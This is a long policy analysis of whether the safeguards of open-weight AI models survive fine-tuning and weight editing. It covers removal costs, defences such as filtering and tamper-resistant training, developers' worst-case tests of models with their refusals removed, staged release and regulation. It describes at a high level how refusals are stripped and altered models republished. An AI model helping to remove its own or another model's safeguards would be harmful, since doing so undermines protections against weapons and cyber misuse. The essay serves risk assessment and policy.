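Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only those active parameters when it applies the rule. According to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active. On the same assumptions, training it would cost $1.23 on 2 million tokens and $184 on 300 million. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which uses every parameter for every token, the figures would be about $10 and $1,500.

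These are still small sums, but a model with a trillion parameters needs more than one processor. Compressed as tightly as the larger gpt-oss model, it would fill about 560 gigabytes, most of the memory of a server with eight H100s. Fine-tuning every weight without compression takes many times more memory, so the attacker needs a cluster and people who can keep a training job running across it. Even someone with the money might have had trouble finding the machines in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of processor.

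### Data, skill or hardware

Data, skill and hardware are not much of an obstacle for someone who wants to remove refusals from a small model. Weight editing requires no harmful examples, and Tse and colleagues point out that attackers who fine-tune don't have to collect any because the model can generate them. Automated tools have removed most of the need for skill. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 41% of the entries are models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which a good home computer can run.

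Data matters more to someone trying to restore knowledge that a developer filtered out. O'Brien's team notes that one research collection of papers and exam questions on weapons-related subjects cost more than $200,000 to make. That is thousands of times the $26 for computing. The comparison exaggerates the obstacle, since an attacker doesn't need the exams and the biology papers came from a public database. But the collection was a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which would be harder to find. Nobody seems to have measured how much less effective an attack is when the text is poor.

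The main obstacles to altering the largest models are hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from altering them to come mostly from well-resourced groups.

### What protection costs

Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors for about two months. At $3 per processor per hour, that would come to about $17 million, and the newer processors it used would cost more. This is the value of the work that an attacker gets for free. It isn't the price of protection, because Mistral would have trained the model anyway.

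The extra computing needed for protection is much less, though still more than the attacker's. O'Brien's filter took about 20 times as much arithmetic as the 300-million-token attack. It occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, which cost about $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour. A developer can spread that cost by reusing the filter on later models.

Tamper-resistant training can also take more computation than the attacks it is meant to stop. For hazardous knowledge, TAR's training includes 48,000 simulated attack steps, 48 times as many as the attacks that broke it. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes a defence meant to stop an image generator from exploiting pictures their owners have protected. The basic training took about 35 hours, and making it resistant to tampering took another 36. An attacker who undoes the defence has to fine-tune the model only once and can then use it on any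 number of pictures.

A large developer can afford these bills. The other drawbacks mainly affect legitimate users, who may get a much less capable model, as they would with TAR. Filtering reduces capability far less, but it removes a lot of harmless text. O'Brien's word list excluded about 35 million documents from the main training stage. When the team instead removed only documents that its classifier rated more likely hazardous than not, the number fell to about 4 million. By that standard, about 31 million of the excluded documents were probably harmless.

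A defence can also stop users from adapting a model, which is often why they chose open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. Projects like these often depend on retraining or shrinking a model. If a defence makes all further training fail, as SpecDef does, both these users and attackers will probably choose a competitor's unprotected model.

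### One removal serves everyone

The average cost of removing a constraint is a poor guide to how many people can get a model without it. Suppose that 10,000 people want a model with its refusals removed. One of them can do the job for $200, and each of the others would need $10,000 worth of time and equipment. If that one person publishes the result, everyone else pays only for a download. The total spent on removal is then two cents per person, even though the average cost of almost $10,000 makes the safeguard look strong.

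Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use an open-weight model into four tiers. The obstacles in the table are inferences from the cost estimates, not part of their framework.

| Tier | What they can do themselves | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software and published workarounds | Any change to the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one machine with public tools | The size of the largest models |
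| Professional teams | Fine-tune every weight and build a model into larger systems | Scarce data, large clusters |
| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, private data and computing comparable to the developer's | Few |

A barrier that stopped the first two tiers would stop most people working alone, but they could still download whatever a professional team had released. Tse and colleagues therefore consider the interaction between the tiers more important than any single tier.

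On Hugging Face, the people who remove models' refusals tend not to be the ones who compress the models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that only 24% of the accounts that altered models also published compressed copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 altered models. Someone who removes a model's refusals doesn't have to make it easy to run, because someone else usually will.

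Republication also distinguishes open weights from hosted models that customers can fine-tune. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because fine-tuning can also remove the refusals of hosted models such as GPT-3.5. Both kinds of model have this weakness, but OpenAI could shut down an altered GPT-3.5, and its customers could not republish the weights because they never had them.

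Once someone publishes an altered model, other people don't have to pay to alter it themselves, but they still have to pay to run it. An altered Mistral Large 4 would need about eight H100s, which cost $24 an hour at the assumed price. A company can spread that cost across customers by selling access, as the startup with the altered GLM-5.3 does.

### When a small barrier is worth having

Small barriers work best against accidents. A defence that withstands a few hundred steps of ordinary training could prevent most of the accidents that happen when businesses fine-tune a model on their own records. Tse and colleagues add that even safeguards that anyone can switch off help to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users.

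Against deliberate removal, a barrier mostly buys time, and other companies' releases limit how much:

useful delay = the shorter of (a) the time the safeguard holds and (b) the time until an equally capable unprotected model appears.

If a safeguard holds for a year but a rival releases an equally capable model without one after three months, the useful delay is three months. That could still be valuable. Mozilla puts the gap between the best closed and open models at about four months, so three more would nearly double the time that defenders have to prepare with closed models. The extra time is most useful against cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to find and fix software flaws. It helps less against biological weapons, unless a vaccine or a screening programme is nearly ready.

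A developer can delay alteration more reliably by holding back the weights, because outsiders can't alter weights they don't have. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and governments before publishing Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights were public by 29 October.

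A barrier can also reduce the number of groups able to publish an altered model. If n groups can remove a constraint and each has an independent chance q of publishing the result within a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 1%. With 1,000 capable groups, publication is almost certain. If the work requires a large cluster or rare data and only 20 groups can do it, the chance falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, and q is probably much higher for a popular model that hobbyists can alter at home. But they show how, even if Bengio and colleagues' "highly motivated" actors could overcome a barrier, it might still keep an altered model away from everyone else for a while. With 20 capable groups, the chance of publication would still reach 63% after five years, and cheaper computing would probably increase the number of groups.

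## Developers' tests and release decisions

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can run a worst-case test. The developer assumes that the safeguards will fail, so it removes the model's refusals in private and tries to make the model as dangerous as a capable adversary could. It then bases the release decision on what the altered model can do.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that developers of other recent open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. That figure applies only to the version the developer uploads, and a determined attacker will use a modified one.

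### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

For their 2025 test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Removing refusals costs far less than this budget, so the adversary would spend most of the money on adding dangerous skills.

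The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

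OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with it. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate the most that attackers might get from the standard version by tricking it. They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

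| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

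The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored above 20%, their rough estimate for human experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that weakness.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

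The hacking results were less worrying. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 exercises produced a gain on professional-level ones that was too small to distinguish from chance, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. The researchers also used five simulated computer networks that they expected a security professional to be able to break into. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 broke into any of them. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

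Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available to the public, without advancing the frontier much. They write that this conclusion was one of the factors in OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers didn't retrain the Chinese models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those and made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. That bias strengthens their conclusion. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their specialist training data was small and had gaps, their tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

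The margin was also narrow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that on the test of practical know-how, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued. They suggested that methods such as TAR might be needed to keep later releases safe, but the independent tests of TAR give little reason to rely on it.

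### A second developer's test

Only one other developer, Thinking Machines, appears to have published a test of this kind since. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. The company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on subjects related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The altered models provided no new help and did about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and none found that it would meaningfully add to the risk from open models already available.

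Thinking Machines provides weaker evidence than OpenAI because it gives no scores. It also describes only training the models to comply, which is the inexpensive part of an attack, and not training them to improve at biology or hacking. The company says neither model is at the frontier, so the test was less demanding than it would be for the strongest open-weight models.

Government testers don't cover what developers leave untested. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, it measured how well the safeguards resisted hostile prompts. CAISI added that people who run their own copy of the model can get around those safeguards, however well they do on the test.

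### When small additions accumulate

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if the developer holds it back

This measure is appealing because it counts only harm the developer could prevent. As Tse and colleagues put it, an open model that replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. Withholding such a model would protect almost nobody and deprive people of its benefits.

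Small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skill, and developers regard an increase of 3 points as negligible. Ten releases later, the best score could be 70 without any developer having taken a large step, because each new model raises the baseline for judging the next. If a model scoring 60 could help a novice do serious damage, the seventh release would cross that threshold, even though developers would regard its 3-point increase as negligible.

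Wallace and colleagues gave this warning themselves and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. Tse and colleagues also want developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release.

A developer can reply that it controls only its own releases, and that withholding a model achieves little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable one. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, which leaves none of them with a reason to stop. An absolute limit would prevent this if all the leading developers kept to it, which probably requires rules that apply to all of them. Once one developer had ignored the limit, it would be hard to justify holding the others to it, because the dangerous model would already be public. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to what one company's restraint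 can achieve, but a poor one for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

### Four to seven months behind

How fast the additions accumulate depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyberattack capability, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

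The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. The upper figure comes from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released slightly less than seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because AISI has few such simulations, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected network.

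The range fits the leading open model better than it fits other open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even when new. However, at advertised prices, a long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with V4-Pro.

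An open release removes the controls of a hosted service, so it can add risk even when closed models already have the same dangerous skill. This weakens the argument that a short lag behind closed models supports release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with an o3 that never refuses, which assumes that attackers can already use all of o3's capabilities. If o3's safeguards work even moderately well, the comparison understates the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

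The lag also makes the worry about accumulation more concrete. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models kept the same lag, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its estimate whether they will. It also tested only cyber ability, so the lag may be quite different for biology. The next leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, continued the trend by outperforming GLM-5.2 in joint British and American cyber tests, according to NIST. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks.

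The lag helps only defenders who have access to the best closed models and can act on what they find. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs to switch models or the time needed to put a defence in place. Before claiming that withholding a model gives defenders time, a developer should identify who would be delayed, what they could use instead and which protections would be ready before the delay ends.

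### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the company's statement, vetted security partners evaluated the model first in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, including through its online service, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

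eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting flaws.

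Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores. The first test measures how well a model finds known flaws, and the other two measure how well it turns flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

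GLM-5.3 had caught up with leading closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training. Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", though Axios reports that the company trained the model specifically on cyber tasks.

OpenAI's worst-case test may offer only limited reassurance. Wallace and colleagues found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Z.ai more than doubled an open-weight model's score for exploiting flaws with extra training alone. Z.ai had a developer's expertise and resources, which few attackers have. Even so, OpenAI's result may partly reflect the small number of exercises in the test, and a well-funded adversary might do considerably better.

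The delay was useful to defenders. With the announcement, Z.ai opened a public list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. It also trained or otherwise equipped GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate security testing. At least one user complained on Hugging Face, under the heading *More refusals than 5.2*, that the new model refused too much.

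Those refusals didn't last long. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights became public around August 28, about three days before the American startup that Wright describes launched its altered version. Z.ai had acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't control how people modified the model. The two weeks gave security partners a head start but didn't make the safeguards durable.

### Green, yellow and red zones

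In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts models into three zones according to risk.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of refusals or trained for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved users or a hosted service |
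| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

If no one realises that a model belongs in the red zone until its weights are public, people other than its developer have to limit the damage, for example by strengthening their defences.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Nobody controls where people run it or what they connect it to, and every kind of attacker, from ordinary users to well-funded teams, gets it at once. They say developers should judge the model by what the most capable of those attackers could get it to do. They also consider how well society can withstand harm, since better software defences or checks on synthetic DNA orders could make the same model acceptable later.

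Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a hosted model can complete 50% of dangerous tasks and the company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to use it for them. Attackers then succeed 5% of the time. If the model's weights were public and its refusals removed, they would succeed 50% of the time. To keep the rate at 5%, the developer could release only a model that could complete 5% of the tasks. The real difference between hosted and public models depends on how well the hosted safeguards work and how many people try to misuse each model.

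The framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be. Developers using it make an overall judgement, so two companies could put the same model in different zones.

In the yellow zone, staged release keeps a model under control during the early stages, but the controls disappear when the weights are published. If the risk was tolerable only because of those controls, waiting two weeks doesn't make publication safe unless the developer learns something reassuring or defenders fix enough flaws in the meantime. Thinking Machines similarly argues that stages shouldn't lead automatically to publishing the weights.

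Z.ai has an interest in where these lines fall because it makes some of the most capable open-weight models. Three of the framework's eight named contributors work there, and the framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Wagner, who publicly noted that this release was novel, gave feedback on the framework and works for its other co-author, Concordia AI.

Lower thresholds would restrict Z.ai more than most companies, so the framework isn't simply self-serving. Tse and colleagues also say that before publishing weights, developers need to test what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning. The model page for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published before the framework, reports results from 16 capability tests but none from a test after hostile fine-tuning.

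## Government rules, platform duties and the dispute over open release

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai set their own conditions for publishing weights. Governments have also started writing rules for advanced AI models, but most apply before release or to companies that run a model as a service. Hardly any cover someone who downloads the weights and changes them.

### What current rules assume

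The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls this a notable exception, since many legal frameworks don't yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into that category. Developers of those models must test them against hostile use and reduce the risks they find, even if they publish the weights.

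The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. This approach assumes that a safeguard added before release will still work afterwards. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary users and for some accidents, but the experiments on refusals show that it is wrong for anyone who wants to remove the safeguard.

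The person who removes a safeguard may have no duties under these rules. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Removing refusals from Mistral Large 4 with two million tokens of training would take about 6 × 10^17 operations, less than a five-millionth of that. The duties would stay with the original developer, who has no control over the altered copy.

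American policy has mostly left published weights alone. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict them at that point but to keep watching for evidence of danger. It thought rival countries might use American models to strengthen their armed forces, but also that sharing weights could improve relations with allies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, reasoning that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It dropped the whole rule that May.

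*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order of June 2, does not mention open weights. It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber ability. Under the order, the section on this scheme cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence.

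The framework that followed in August covers only closed-source models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once they are released. People familiar with a White House meeting told The Daily Signal that open models could be added later (*SCOOP*, 2026). The government has not published the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown.

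If the worry is durability, excluding open-weight models from the voluntary US review is backwards. A government can ask a company to withdraw a closed model after release, but its last chance to act on an open one is before the weights come out. The exclusion does have a practical reason. The scheme depends on companies wanting to please the US government, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that "China doesn't care about that." Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so the review would probably miss them anyway.

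Özcan and colleagues write that China's 2023 measures on AI services apply to open and closed models alike, but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities. In September 2025, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warned in a non-binding governance framework that flaws in an open-source model can spread to the models people build from it.

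### The case for conditions on release

Few of the people arguing for limits want a general ban. According to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting one after critics accused the company of doing so. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and backed mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system in which developers may open a model further as they demonstrate more safety.

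Their case starts from the facts that removing refusals is cheap and that a developer can't recall or monitor copies of the model. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, connects this lack of monitoring with the large sums that closed-model companies spend to prevent theft of their weights. None of this matters much until a model can help with something very dangerous, but from then on a mistaken release can't be undone.

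A simple calculation shows how much the permanence matters. Suppose a developer can publish now, or wait a year, find out whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it isn't. Let B be the benefit to the public of having the weights during that year, p the chance that the model is dangerous, and D the damage it would do if it were. Publishing now is the better choice only if:

B > p × D

If B is 1, p is 2% and D is 100, all invented values, the right-hand side is 2 and the developer should wait. If the model were on a hosted service, the developer could shut it down when the danger became clear, which might limit the damage to 10. The right-hand side would then be 0.2, and the developer should go ahead. A model that is too risky to offer as a download can therefore still be acceptable as a hosted service.

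Nobody knows the real values, and evidence about D is thin. In July 2026 the head of a counterterrorism organisation reported more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI had given operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count doesn't separate altered models from ordinary ones. The organisation had also tested 27 models with harmful requests, and only 57% of all the answers were full refusals. Two of the models had had their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing safeguards clearly made models help more readily, but many ordinary models already helped fairly readily, so removal is only part of the problem.

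### The case against restriction

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models. The signatories argue that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they depend on, because they can inspect a model, change it and run it on their own machines (Microsoft, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December, pointing to lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026).

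Cost is a good argument for open release. Any company with servers can sell access to a public model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition between these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Open weights also help with privacy, and with research and testing, as Casper and colleagues point out.

Supporters of conditions can accept nearly all of this. A high threshold would affect only the most capable models, and a hospital that wants to summarise its records doesn't need the best available hacking model. Opponents reply that thresholds can move and that large companies can afford tests and lawyers more easily than small ones. *Responsibility follows control*, whose author favours open weights, describes the dispute as partly about whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the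 largest labs. Both camps have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

Defenders' needs are a stronger argument for open release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The alternative is to give approved defenders early access to closed models, but then someone has to decide who is approved. Axios found it unclear who the "trusted partners" under the American framework would be, or whether any foreign government would qualify. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software could easily be left out. But publishing the weights gives attackers the same tool on the same day, and a defender who finds a flaw still has to get everyone to install the fix.

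Many governments want open-weight models for the independence they offer. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, quotes a Malaysian description of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". A government does control the file itself, since no vendor can take it back, but Sharma argues that countries come to depend on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around a model, and above all on the next release. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, which consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, similarly warns Europe about replacing one dependency with another.

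The most common objection to restricting open release is that somebody else will release an equally capable model anyway. A Brookings article calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the US lead in AI. A Just Security article argues that controls can no longer decide who leads, because open releases and the people who adapt them are spread around the world.

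This objection is weaker than it seems, because it shrinks both sides of the inequality. If a rival publishes an equivalent model, withholding this one prevents little damage but also deprives the public of little, since people can use the rival's. The developer and its country still lose by withholding, which is why so much of the American debate is about leadership. Leadership is a legitimate interest, and there may also be a safety argument for it. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world builds on those. The proposal would help most against accidents and casual misuse, since nobody yet knows how to make an open model that stays safe with hostile users.

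### What each policy needs to be true

The policies under discussion depend on different assumptions, and the evidence on durability supports some much better than others.

| Policy | It works only if |
|---|---|
| Required refusal training | Much of the harm would come from people who use a model as released |
| Required resistance tests | A safeguard that survives the test will also survive real attackers |
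| Capability thresholds | Testers can measure what a model could do after others have altered it |
| Staged access | Defenders can finish something useful before the weights come out |
| Export controls | The weights, or the chips needed to run them, are still in few hands |
| Duties for hosts and service providers | Many users of altered models depend on a small number of companies |
| Safe harbours | The evaluation that earns legal protection covers altered versions |
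| Investment in defences | The defences are ready before a dangerous model is public |

Requiring refusal training would add little work for most developers, because they already do it, and would put some pressure on those who don't. The training can reduce casual misuse, but it can't stop anyone willing to alter a model or download an altered one. A legislator might try to address this by holding developers liable whenever someone removes that training from their models. Developers could reliably avoid liability only by keeping their weights private, so such a law would effectively ban open release.

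The counterterrorism article of July 2026 centers on a proposal for resistance tests, in which every developer of a leading open-weight model would try to remove the model's safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is very capable, the author wants the developer to restrict or cancel the release, though he or she otherwise considers open models a considerable good. The author knew of no major release with a published test of this kind, but in 2025 OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss and reported what the altered model could do.

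OpenAI's version is also the better template for a law. Ordinary refusals have been so easy to remove that a developer can predict the result of a resistance test without running it. A pass would prove little, as TAR showed. It is safer to assume that someone will remove the refusals and to test what the model can do without them.

The same article also calls for common safety tests before release, designed by specialists in each kind of harm and agreed internationally within months. The tests would score how readily a model helps separately from how useful its help is. Developers would have to publish the results, which would make models easier to compare. For open weights, though, the usefulness score should count most in a release decision.

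A capability threshold fits the evidence best because it doesn't rely on refusals, but capability is hard to measure. The EU uses training compute as a rough proxy, but GLM-5.3 became far better at exploiting software flaws through post-training on the same base model as its predecessor. A threshold based on total training compute would hardly have reflected that improvement. The American order measures capability directly, but only in cyber, so a model could be very helpful to someone making a pathogen and still not be covered. A developer must also leave a margin for later improvements, because people will keep training its model with methods that didn't exist when it was tested.

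Staged access doesn't depend on durable constraints either, as long as defenders use the delay. The 30 days in the American framework could give security teams a head start on repairing software, as Z.ai's shorter delay did.

### Where export controls can and can't reach

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. This was drastic, but it stopped people from using the models. If the weights had been public, the same requirement would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy.

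Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints. Two possible chokepoints are the weight file before publication and the hardware. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, in which a company uses advanced chips in another country's data centres without importing them. CNAS describes this as a practice of Chinese companies. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models and make the largest ones harder to run, but it doesn't prevent someone from running a small altered model on a home computer.

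Requiring an export license to publish weights would be much more disruptive. Another article in Just Security points out that developers would have to verify their users' identities, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market calls for abandoning export controls altogether, arguing that they fail to achieve their aims and carry serious costs. That goes too far if it includes controls on unpublished weights, because those can still have an effect.

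Keeping foreign weights out is even harder. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, and that the Treasury secretary had said sanctions were "on the table". But a ban on downloading might not be lawful. Every restriction Congress has enacted, including an instruction to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, applies to the government's own purchasing. The government can enforce these rules because it controls the machines. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a wider ban.

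China's government could do more than the American government to limit new open weights, because it has authority over the companies that publish most of the strongest ones. It has announced draft export controls, which CNAS, introducing its analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. Such controls could prevent future releases, but they couldn't retrieve weights that are already public, such as those of R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

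### Duties for hosts and for companies that run models

No one can monitor a model running on a private machine, but most people who use the largest open-weight models rent access from a company that runs them. That company can see a customer's account, payments and pattern of use. The counterterrorism article therefore proposes duties along the whole supply chain, including for infrastructure providers, the sites that store models and the companies that run them. It singles out the companies that run models, arguing that they could make proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. Truth on the Market, which opposes most restrictions, also argues that firms providing access are often well placed to act.

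The proposal suits large models much better than small ones. Someone who wants a trillion-parameter model with its value constraints removed has to own a small cluster or find a seller, and a government can regulate sellers in its own country. Someone content with an 8-billion-parameter model can just download one. A service in a permissive country could sell to customers anywhere, which would weaken the duty, but those customers would still have fewer and riskier suppliers.

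The useful duties for sites that host models are modest. They include removing models advertised for attacks, acting against people who repeatedly upload them, and applying the rules consistently. Hugging Face has sometimes enforced its rules inconsistently.

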